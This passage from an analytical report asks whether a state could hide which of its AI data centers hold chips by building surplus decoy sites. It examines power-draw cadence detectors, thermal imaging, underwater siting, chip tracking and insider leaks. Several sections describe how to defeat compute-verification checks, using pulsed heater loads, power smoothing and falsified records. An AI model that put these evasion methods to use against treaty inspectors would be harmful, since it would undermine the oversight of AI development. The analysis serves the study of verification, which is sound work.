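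Slow grid connections can have a similar effect. xAI expected to build its Colossus 2 site up to a gigawatt in 12 months, and many grid connections take longer than that. A fast builder without its own power station could finish a shell and then wait a year or more for electricity.

Overbuilding could produce many more surplus sites. S&P Global's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* (2026) notes growing concern that AI will not need all the data centers that companies are planning. If demand fell short, a country might have dozens of powered buildings with no chips in them, and could use them as decoys without paying for them again. JLL's 97 percent occupancy figure suggests that this had not happened to the world's commercial data centers by the start of 2026. Sites left over from a crash would have a public history of lost tenants and unpaid loans, from which a rival could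 learn that they were empty.

### Cheap decoys in Ukraine

Decoys can cost less than this. Two American air-defense officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how Ukraine protects its Patriot batteries with imitations made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. In their opening example, a Russian drone crew finds what looks like a launcher, a generator and a radar, and attack drones destroy the apparent radar. Russian state media celebrate the strike, but a real Patriot in the same area shoots down a missile the next day. Russian bloggers then notice that the video shows wooden interceptors and a man calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreckage.

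Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025, and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots to defend itself. The officers take this as a sign that the decoys work. It is suggestive, but Russia might have exaggerated its successes even without being fooled by decoys.

Such crude imitations can succeed because Russian crews have little time and often have to judge from low-resolution pictures. Ukrainian air defenses threaten the better surveillance drones, and jamming degrades the video. Ukrainian teams also stay near the decoys and move the parts around to make them look occupied. Even if the Russians later realize their mistake, the decoy has given the real battery time to fire or drive away.

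A data center cannot move, so a rival can photograph it throughout its construction, compare it with others and study it for years before deciding to strike. A decoy that fools the rival only briefly is therefore of little use. The costs are also the reverse of those in Ukraine, where the defender clearly gains when Russia uses a weapon on a painted wooden decoy. A missile that hits a surplus data center misses the chips, which are elsewhere, but still destroys up to $1.2 billion of buildings and equipment.

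Cheap decoys might still be useful against an attacker with poor sensors or little time. The officers warn against insisting on a perfect decoy, and a data-center equivalent might be a bare building with imitation cooling units on the roof, at perhaps a tenth of the price of a surplus site. But it would be risky to assume that a weaker enemy has only its own satellites and drones to rely on. According to the same article, Russia has been sharing intelligence with Iran to help it choose targets.

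## What electricity use gives away

A surplus site with a working substation and cooling plant could look like a filled site in a satellite photograph. It would also have to use electricity like one, because a rival who could measure its consumption might be able to tell the difference without seeing inside the building. How much the measurements reveal depends on how often readings are taken and how close to the chips.

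### A large, steady load

A data center full of AI chips draws a large, nearly constant amount of electricity around the clock, while most commercial buildings use far more by day than at night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce international agreements on AI, describes this steady load as the pattern to look for in a utility's records. Ten thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts. The review cites an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are larger than that, though this is probably an undercount.

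Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly flat loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, not much less than the 100-megawatt sites in the earlier example. A flat load of this size therefore doesn't prove that a site is running AI. A bank of electric heaters could also produce the same load.

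Low electricity use is much more informative. If a site built for 100 megawatts uses only enough for lights and a few pumps, month after month, it almost certainly has no working chips, because few owners would leave billions of dollars of equipment switched off. A state whose rival can obtain monthly consumption figures therefore has to run dummy loads, and pay for the electricity, for as long as it wants to hide which sites are empty.

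### The training cadence

The load is nearly flat over a day but can vary widely within a second. In a training run, each chip works on its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips must then combine their results before any can start the next portion. A chip's arithmetic circuits are busy while it calculates but partly idle while it exchanges results, so power use falls during each exchange. One round of calculating and exchanging is an *iteration*, and the resulting rise and fall in power is the *training cadence*.

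Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this load using published measurements of chips and servers. In their model, a training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second. Calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of each iteration, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, has a slower cycle, and power falls by about 80 percent.

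No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished, so the dips in their power use happen together. The swings of 10,000 synchronized chips add up to 10,000 times the swing of one, whereas independent swings would typically add up to only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000). Ko and Zhu assume that one large run takes 90 percent of a site's AI power. At a site with 100 megawatts of computers, the load would then fall by roughly 27 megawatts (0.9 × 0.3 × 100) about once a second.

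The power supplies and transformers between the chips and the grid normally store too little energy to cover a dip of a few tenths of a second, so the cadence reaches the site's main meter unless the operator smooths it. Engineers already treat these swings as a practical problem. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reproduces how a large job on racks of H100s alternates between high and low power use, and says that swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which describes training campuses of 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, warns that such swings can overwhelm local transformers and power lines designed for smoother industrial loads.

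### Following a cadence that wanders

An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole training run for seconds to hours, which changes the frequency of the cadence and makes it harder to find. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a way to track the changing frequency in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method is meant for an inspector with a power meter who suspects that a site is secretly training a model, while its operator claims to be running only *inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests.

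They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. They took Ko and Zhu's model of training, added the wandering and wrote their own model of inference. The main job in each simulated facility, either training or inference, has a 90 percent share of the power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector works like this:

1. It divides five minutes of readings from the facility's meter into overlapping 16-second frames.
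2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median frequency in that frame.
3. It searches for the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about too much.
4. It flags the facility if the best path scores above a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that only 1 percent of the simulated inference facilities would exceed it.

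For n frames, a path's score is

(1/n) × [sum of L − sum of |Δk|]

where L is the logarithm of the relative strength in each frame, and Δk is the number of frequency steps the path moves between one frame and the next. A wandering cadence still scores highly because the path can follow it. Inference also causes strong fluctuations, but their frequency changes from frame to frame, so a path that follows them loses points for every jump.

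This tracker found every training run when the cadence typically wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 percent in the most erratic case. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of the steady runs but only 23 percent of those whose cadence wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the tracker's detection rate fell to 33 percent. A billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would miss the cadence.

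Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight general ways to hide the cadence, such as making the timing irregular or mixing the run with other work. The tracker still found at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 variations. Only varying the amount of work greatly between iterations hid a large share of runs. The strongest version of this method hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations.

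Training runs last much longer than five minutes, however, so an inspector can combine evidence from many observations. This caught 44 percent of the concealed runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about one facility in a thousand. Watching for longer would catch few of the rest. A small language model trained with this concealment also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, or 81 percent more with tuned settings. That model had only 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Leading AI models are thousands of times larger, so the penalty for them could be quite different.

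All these detection rates depend on the simulation being realistic. Ko and Zhu report that researchers at AWS and Meta found the training model consistent with their experience, but companies keep their facility-scale measurements private, so outsiders cannot check the model properly.

### When the owner wants false alarms

An operator hiding a training run wants the detector not to flag it, but the owner of surplus sites would be happy for the detector to flag every site, empty or filled, because the rival then could not tell which were filled. Some of the detector's limitations would help the owner achieve this.

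The tracker detects a regular rise and fall in power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training a model, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI, a regular stream of inference requests and a power controller that switched on and off every 2.5 seconds. They tested the loads on three classifiers that used more information than the tracker alone, and each classifier labeled all five as training at least 97 percent of the time. If a crude on-off cycle is enough, heaters that pulse about once a second would probably be labeled as training too.

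In the 25-site example, suppose the rival can run the tracker at every site, all five filled sites are training, and the tracker has a 96 percent chance of flagging each one. If the surplus sites use steady heaters and each has only a 1 percent chance of being flagged, the tracker raises the chance that 12 strikes destroy all five filled sites from 1.5 percent to about 88 percent. If the heaters pulse and each surplus site has a 97 percent chance of being flagged, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly one, and the rival can do little better than guess.

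A rival who expected surplus sites would use a different detector, though. Kimpson and colleagues built theirs to separate training from inference, and one built to separate training from pulsed heaters might rely on the small irregularities of a real run. Kimpson and colleagues point out that no detector can separate two loads if their power readings follow the same statistical distribution, but the owner would have to achieve that match with cheap equipment. Playing back recordings of real training runs might come close, if the owner varied them so that no two sites ever showed the same sequence.

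Kimpson and colleagues excluded operators who imitate training, because someone hiding a training run has no reason to create evidence of one. But one of their five test loads would serve as an imitation. It carries out every step of training and then discards the result, so its power use is identical to that of real training, even when measured by a sensor attached to a chip. This load needs working AI chips, which a surplus site lacks. A surplus site's heaters might fool someone reading a meter at the substation, but not an inspector with enough access to attach a sensor to a chip, who would see that the site has none.

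Pulsed heaters would also disturb the grid. Twenty of them, each imitating a 100-megawatt site, would add 20 power swings of about 27 megawatts each to those from real training. In Ko and Zhu's simulations, spreading data centers around the grid caused larger oscillations than placing them close together, because the scattered sites set off more of the grid's natural oscillations. Surplus sites spread around a country could have the same effect.

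### Smoothing the filled sites

The owner could instead remove the cadence from the filled sites' power use, so that steady heaters would be enough at the surplus ones. A battery or similar store could discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while they exchange results, so the site would draw steady power. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough store would erase the signal at a meter on the grid side of it, but they do not model one. Storage would not slow the training, but it would need power electronics large enough to handle the full swing in load, and it would wear out from charging and discharging at every iteration.

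Operators already have reason to smooth a data center's power use, because doing so protects the grid and their own power systems, so a rival could not assume that a smoothed site had something to hide. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes a hybrid energy storage system. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software method that needs no battery, in which a small program draws up to 800 watts, apparently per chip, to even out the load. The program completely removed the pulses caused by training on a region-scale cluster, which is stronger evidence than a simulation.

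Smoothing looks like the better option for a state with surplus sites. The Air Force likewise preferred to eliminate a signature before trying to copy it. With smoothing, the state could use dummy loads nearly as simple as those planned for the MX decoy shelters. But smoothing would have to work at every filled site all the time. If it failed for an hour while a rival was recording, the rival could identify that site, and the state could not quickly move the chips elsewhere, whereas the Air Force could have moved a missile.

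An inspector allowed inside could get around the energy storage by placing a meter between it and the chips. A meter on the storage itself would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

### How much computing the energy shows

A site's total energy use might seem to reveal how much computing it does, but the connection is loose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

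power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only total electricity use. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the variation came from the number format, which determines how precisely the chip stores each number. Even within one common format, the energy varied by a factor of two, mainly because of differences in the data.

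An operator could therefore run its declared work in a way that uses little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work as a share of the most work the machine could do in the declared format. The share can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format, and in the worst case a power meter cannot rule out hidden work of 116 percent. In an experiment, they hid 41 percent. The worst case could fall to about 6 percent with further checks and assumptions, such as rerunning the declared work, observing the chip's clock speed and assuming that the hidden work is of a particular kind. Inspectors do not yet have a reliable way to observe the clock speed.

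These results apply to single chips, not whole facilities, and they assume that the declared work took place. A power meter cannot confirm that assumption, which is false at a surplus site, where heaters use energy without performing any operations. Energy use can therefore set an upper limit on a site's computing but not a lower one. A rival can rule out a site that uses too little electricity, but needs other evidence to show that a site using plenty contains chips.

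### Inside and outside the fence

The most detailed measurements need access to the racks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from the same type of chip, with periods of training hidden in declared inference. An inspector might be able to install such sensors under a treaty. A hostile state would more likely have to tamper with a substation, recruit someone who works there, or rely on what it can detect from a distance.

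| Evidence | Who could obtain it | What it shows | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current at a chip's supply cables | Inspector with access to the racks | Type of work | Demonstrated on real chips |
| Power at the main meter, at least twice a second | Inspector, or a spy at the substation | Training-like cadence | Detection only simulated |
| Substations, power lines and generators | Anyone with good satellite images | Approximate power capacity | Demonstrated at a distance |
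| Permits and company documents | Anyone, if they are public | Planned capacity | Demonstrated at a distance |
| Utility records | The utility, or someone who steals its data | Energy used | Records are real; untested against dummy loads |
| Oscillations in grid frequency | Anyone with suitable instruments on the same grid | Possible training somewhere on the grid | Mostly simulated; locating a site not demonstrated |

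Outsiders can find large data centers without anyone's cooperation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers for Epoch AI's database used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, even though they looked only for large sites. But this kind of evidence mostly shows how much electricity a site could use, so it would not distinguish a filled site from a surplus site with the same substation.

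Utility records show how much electricity a site uses, but an inspector would need the utility's cooperation to see them, and a rival would have to steal them. A state running a deception could also falsify them. Monthly or hourly records don't show the cadence, so steady heaters would imitate the computers' electricity use well enough. A site with its own power station and no grid connection would leave no utility records, though the power station would be conspicuous.

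An observer much further away could detect training through the grid. Alternating current normally runs at 50 or 60 cycles a second across a whole network, and changes in load push it slightly above or below that. Someone with the right instrument can measure the change from a wall socket hundreds of miles away. Ko and Zhu simulated the effect on simplified models of the western and eastern North American grids. In the western model, seven one-gigawatt data centers made up 11.5 percent of the load and caused frequency swings of up to about 0.2 cycles a second. In the eastern model, the largest swings were about 0.1 cycles a second.

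A single 100-megawatt site would have a much smaller effect. If the swing shrank in proportion to the load, it would be about 0.003 cycles a second on the western grid, and the rival would have to distinguish it from the swings from every other site training at the time. The swing would be larger on a small national grid. Ko and Zhu's test grids had unstable natural oscillations from the start, which probably made the effect look bigger than it would be on a well-controlled grid.

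Finding the source would be harder still, and Ko and Zhu do not attempt it. When they reduced the generators' inertia, which normally steadies the grid, the grid's own oscillations largely hid the distinctive pattern of the data centers' load. Generators in different parts of the grid also swung in opposite directions. Ko and Zhu cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to real oscillations near one cycle a second, but they give no example of anyone using these to locate a data center. Smoothing the filled sites' power use would also weaken the disturbance, and pulsed heaters at decoy sites would create a false one.

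### Why inference sites are harder to classify

Some filled sites may spend most of their time on inference instead of training, and their power use has no steady cadence for the tracker to follow. A server typically handles many requests together and adds new ones as others finish, so its workload changes at every step. Servers also fluctuate independently, so much of the variation cancels out. With 10,000 similar servers, the fluctuation as a share of the total would be about a hundredth of what it is for one. The total load may be fairly smooth and change gradually with users' demand. An ordinary cloud data center could produce much the same load, and so could heaters that follow a recording of real demand.

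In the 25-site example, if all five filled sites ran inference, the tracker would have only about a 1 percent chance of flagging each one, and perhaps a similarly low chance of flagging each steady dummy load. Its readings would then be almost useless for choosing targets.

Research on inference loads is also less developed. Ko and Zhu leave inference out of their model because they assume it is intermittent, small in scale and housed in separate low-power facilities. That poorly describes a large site serving a popular AI product. Kimpson and colleagues had to create their own model of inference loads, which they have not checked against measurements. They also warn that some inference may look like training, because servers that process only incoming prompts, or a large batch of tests run offline, may repeat a regular cycle of power use that sets off the detector.

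Mixing training and inference sites would not necessarily protect both. If the training sites' electricity use still pulsed, a rival that wanted to stop a training run could ignore every site with a steady load. Only the surplus sites with pulsed dummy loads would then protect the training sites, however many others the state had built.

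## What heat, construction and deliveries give away

A site that draws 100 megawatts of electricity gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, whether the electricity runs through AI chips or banks of heaters. A rival with a good thermal camera could therefore recognize a surplus site with its power off, but it could not tell chips from heaters of equal power by total heat alone. To do that, it would also have to look at each site's construction, its deliveries and what its workers say.

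### Heat seen from above

Free thermal images from public satellites are too coarse to pick out a cooling plant. Landsat-8 measures surface temperature in pixels 100 meters across. *HeatMat* (2026) says the satellite returns every 16 days and is accurate to about 3 degrees Celsius. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has 70-meter pixels and returns every four days, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026).

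One Landsat pixel covers a hectare. Koopmanschap and Barten say a 10-megawatt data center fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, so a 100-megawatt one might cover two hectares, or two pixels. Suppose its outdoor cooling units fill a tenth of a pixel and are 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings. They would raise the pixel's average temperature by about 2 degrees, which is within the measurement error. Repeated images might still reveal a change at the site, but not which equipment caused it.

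The company SatVu sells much sharper images. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalog entry from an imagery marketplace, lists 3.5-meter resolution, day and night modes, and daily revisits for the company's HotSat satellites. More than 800 pixels of that size fit into one Landsat pixel. Epoch AI measured the cooling-tower fans at a Google data center in Omaha at 5.5 meters across. Clouds would hide the heat from cooling equipment, but in clear weather HotSat-2 might show each of these fans as a warm spot one or two pixels wide. The smaller fans on an air-cooled chiller would blur together, but a row of chillers should still stand out.

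SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says it shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. The image probably came from the HotSat-1 satellite, since *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that its successor, HotSat-2, had not yet launched. SatVu's *Hot or Not* describes using HotSat-2 to trace heat to individual machines at a natural gas plant, including long arrays of fan-cooled heat exchangers. SatVu is advertising its own product, but the claims are plausible at this resolution.

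Thermal images also reveal little about what a data center is computing. The site in the Rockdale image was mining bitcoin, but its warm chillers would look much the same if the machines inside were training an AI model. The monitoring company SynMax overlooks this when it calls drone images of warm cooling equipment at Abilene "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular Nvidia system. The images show only that something inside was producing heat, so SynMax must have identified the chips from another source.

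A thermal camera can't measure a data center's total heat precisely, because it mainly records surface temperatures and most of the heat leaves in moving air or evaporated water. A dummy load would therefore need to match a real site's heat output only roughly, but it would have to warm the right equipment in the right order. Heaters in one hall would leave the chillers beside the other halls cold. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images can reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before its owner announces it. The owner of a surplus site would have to switch on its heaters gradually, hall by hall, as if workers were installing racks.

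### Hiding the heat in the sea

A state that could hide the heat from its filled sites could leave the surplus ones cold and save the cost of running dummy loads. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme way to hide the heat, in which a state evades a treaty by placing the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. The computers would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and sit in 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares at a depth of about 35 meters.

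For each degree of warming, water carries more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air. A current passing over the pods would therefore warm only slightly:

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

Teague and colleagues assume that a cluster 100 meters wide releases 200 megawatts of heat, which mixes through 10 meters of water. A current of 0.17 meters a second would then limit the temperature rise to 0.3 degrees, about the size of natural variations in sea temperature. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the rise would usually be smaller. Landsat-8's images are too coarse to help much in detecting it, and HotSat-2 works in the wrong part of the infrared spectrum to measure absolute sea temperature accurately.

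Still water is a much worse hiding place. By one estimate, 150 megawatts would warm the surface of a lake or sheltered inlet by about 0.7 degrees, or by 2.4 degrees in summer, when only the top layer mixes. The estimate assumes that the heat spreads evenly, so a plume that reached the surface in one place would be easier to see. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases its heat at the surface. A coastal data center that piped its warm water into the sea might leave a similar but smaller visible trail.

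Sound would reveal little. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum. Ships, offshore platforms and wind farms make a similar hum, so detecting it would not identify a data center.

Construction would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that an underwater data center needs. A rival could track those ships and watch the shipyards able to build pressure-resistant hulls. Repairs would bring ships back to the site. No underwater data center has come close to this size. Microsoft's best-known experiment drew 240 kilowatts, and a partly submerged facility near Shanghai was drawing 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

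Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding computers underground or in ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier than hiding them underwater. For a state that only wants its filled and surplus sites to look alike, heaters on land are easier still. Electricity for a 100-megawatt dummy load would cost $131 million a year by the highest of the earlier estimates, but heaters need no hulls, cable ships or underwater repairs.

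### Finding a data center and knowing what it holds

Satellites are already good at finding large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every site in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed the only four smaller sites, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so its real limit could be anywhere between about 3 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

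Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they look out of place beside a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A one-megawatt data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A data center of a tenth of a megawatt fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

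The 100-megawatt sites in the earlier example are far above these limits, so the state should assume that a rival will find all 25. The state would want the rival to find the surplus sites, because a classifier that flags every site does not help the rival choose among them.

A human analyst can learn more from the same images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes features visible at 50-centimeter resolution, such as substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The details vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations may be indoors because of the heat.

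Epoch AI goes a step further and estimates how much computing power a site can support. It counts the cooling units, measures their fans and floor space, and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then it calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. In Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Where Epoch could check the method against other evidence, the results ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch suggests that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

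The method can also produce large errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious outdoor fans. Epoch therefore checks its estimates against permits, company statements and other sources. Estimates from six sources for the total capacity of each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

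This evidence shows how many chips a site could run rather than how many it has. Unless a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner has been buying and the number from the site's power. The latest version of Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 1,019,000 H100-equivalents for 824 megawatts. At that ratio, Epoch would credit a convincing 100-megawatt surplus site with about 124,000 H100-equivalents it did not have.

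Epoch AI tries to distinguish finished buildings from working ones. The March version of its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described four more buildings as complete and roofed but still being fitted out, and did not count them as operational. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a finished building is operating. That works when the owner has no reason to deceive anyone, but a dummy load could heat an empty building and make it look operational.

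A large data center can take years to build, which would give a rival plenty of time to look for mistakes in a decoy. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists a site in Shackelford County, Texas, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts and a current capacity of zero. Before the roofs go on, anyone with suitable images might see layout differences that the finished buildings would hide.

A surplus site would also need believable paperwork. Air-quality permits in the United States list backup generators and their capacity, and applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. A state that bought fewer generators for its surplus sites would save money but risk revealing which sites were surplus. Having fewer generators would not be conclusive evidence, because some real data centers, especially the largest AI sites, also have backup capacity far below their peak demand. A government that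 controls its own permits could keep them secret, but would have to do so for every site.

### Chips, deliveries and people

OTA's other two classes of MX signature were operational clues from the way crews worked, and internal information, which an observer could piece together. The table lists data-center equivalents, with a rough judgment of how hard each would be to copy.

| Evidence | What the state would need | Difficulty |
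|---|---|---|
| Fiber connections | Similar cables and some imitation traffic | Low |
| Truck deliveries | Crates of matching size and weight, on a similar schedule | Moderate |
| Staffing | Similar numbers of people, shifts and parked cars | Moderate |
| Maintenance | Regular repairs and shipments of spare parts | Moderate to high |
| Suppliers' records | Similar orders for racks, switches and cooling parts | High |
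| Chip purchases, customs and export records | More chips, or no record of which site received them | High |
| People who talk | Silence or convincing lies from everyone who has seen inside | Very high |

Advanced chips are hard to buy without leaving a record because very few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. China's own production is also hard to conceal. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

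A rival could use such totals to estimate how many sites the state can fill, but not which ones. In the 25-site example, the rival already knows the number is five, so the totals do little harm. A delivery address would do far more harm. The state could have every shipment sent to one central warehouse and distribute the chips from there. Foreign customs and export records would then show only the warehouse's address, although someone in the government would still need to know where the chips went next.

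A state that imports its chips may also struggle to hide which sites hold them, because the chips could be tracked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. In one approach, a chip would prove its location by responding to servers around the world, which would measure how long each response took. This might reveal only the chip's general area, but that could be enough to identify the site if the surplus sites were far apart. The approach probably requires more secure chips than those now in use.

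Like chips, network equipment is a specialized purchase that could reveal which sites are in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden data centers. A state would already have bought most of the building, power and cooling equipment for its surplus sites, but not the network that connects the chips. In one design that Teague and colleagues cite, 8,192 chips need 256 switches in the first layer of the network and 36 in the second. Buying switches for empty halls would be expensive, and a supplier might notice if the switches never needed support or replacement parts.

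Maintenance also helps distinguish a working site from a decoy. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one roughly every half hour. Not every interruption would need a technician, but common repairs include unplugging network connections and cleaning dust from optical fibers. A decoy hall of heaters needs much less maintenance. The owner could schedule fake repairs and bring in boxes of spare parts, but then the technicians would know about the deception.

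TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. The sources also said that DeepSeek would use the chips for inference and had no current plans to use them for training. These plans may change, but the sources disclosed the chips' type, number, region and purpose before the chips arrived, which is much of what a state with surplus sites would need to hide. The order would also be hard to hide because existing stocks could not supply a one-gigawatt site, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

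Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for checking compliance with AI agreements. A hostile intelligence service could also get information from workers, through bribes or other methods. The state could keep guards and drivers out of the halls so that they never learned what was inside. It could not keep out the electricians and cooling technicians, and those at the surplus sites would know as much about their building as those at the filled ones.

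### Moving 100 megawatts of computers

The Air Force could have hidden the MX missiles again by moving them to different shelters. To do the same with AI chips, a state would have to empty one data center and fill another.

If each rack draws 100 kilowatts and weighs 1.5 metric tons, a 100-megawatt site has 1,000 racks. Together they weigh 1,500 tons, between six and seven times as much as an MX missile with its launcher. At ten racks per truck, moving them would take 100 truckloads, each worth about $26 million at Epoch's prices for servers and networking.

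The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Stop the jobs and save the data.
2. Disconnect each rack from its power supply and network cables.
3. Close and detach the coolant hoses, and drain the rack so that it cannot leak on the road.
4. Pack, transport and unload the racks.
5. Attach the hoses at the new site, fill the system with coolant and check for leaks.
6. Reconnect the power and network, then test everything together.

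The network could be the slowest part of the move. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Huawei system that connects 384 AI chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks with 6,912 optical modules, or 432 per rack. Even at a quarter of that density, a site with 1,000 racks would have 108,000 modules, and some would work badly after the move.

Suppose a team of four needs eight hours to remove and pack a rack and 16 hours to install and test it. Moving 1,000 racks would then take 24,000 team-hours. Fifty teams working around the clock could finish in 20 days, and testing the whole network might bring the total to a month. If the filled site costs $850 million a year, as Epoch's figures suggest, a month out of use wastes about $70 million. The labor figures are guesses, but even if they were three times too high, the move would take much longer than the nine to 12 hours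 planned for reshuffling the MX missiles, and too long to respond to an attack warning.

The move might be hard to notice from space. A hundred truckloads over 20 days is only five a day, and many large sites receive more than that. Teague and colleagues similarly note that equipment for data centers disguised as industrial buildings can arrive in ordinary shipments. A satellite that passed once a day could easily miss the trucks. Someone watching both gates would have a much better chance of noticing the move, particularly with 200 technicians working at a time.

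Heat could also reveal the move. As workers removed racks, the old site's chillers would give off less heat unless a dummy load replaced the heat from the racks, and the new site would have to switch off its heaters as the racks came on. Every filled site would therefore need its own dummy load for when its chips left. Any training cadence would also have to look the same at both sites throughout the move.

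To hide the destination among all 20 surplus sites, the state would have to send a similar convoy to each one. That would mean 2,000 truckloads, 1,900 of them carrying imitation racks. The drivers would not need to know which loads were real, but workers at the other 19 sites would have to spend weeks knowingly pretending to install equipment.

A state could move its computers more easily if it built them into shipping containers from the start. Subsea Cloud, a company that proposes underwater data centers, has announced a design that puts about 800 servers in a 20-foot container and draws around one megawatt. If that design worked on land, 100 containers could replace the 1,000 separate racks, and workers would have far fewer connections to make. A container with heaters inside would be a fairly close equivalent of the MX mass simulator. But Teague and colleagues could not confirm that Subsea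 Cloud has any working installations.

Containers would also have to sit close together. The copper cables that link neighboring racks reach about three meters, and the usual optical cables in the first layer of the network reach about 50 meters. To handle a large training run, a hundred containers would have to be carefully arranged to stay within those cable lengths.

### How long the secret lasts

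If the chips never move, everything the rival learns about them stays useful. Old satellite images stay useful too, because an analyst who finds a difference between real and decoy sites in the fourth year can look for it in pictures from the first. Even a small yearly risk of discovery can therefore defeat the scheme within a few years.

Suppose that 50 people at each of the 25 sites know what it contains, and each has a 1 in 200 chance per year of telling the rival. The chance that a site's contents remain secret for a year is 0.995^50, or about 78 percent. The rival hears only true reports and believes them. It uses its 12 strikes first on the sites it knows are filled, ignores those it knows are surplus, and divides any remaining strikes among the others.

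| Years without moving the chips | Sites whose contents are still secret | Average surviving filled sites, out of five |
|---|---|---|
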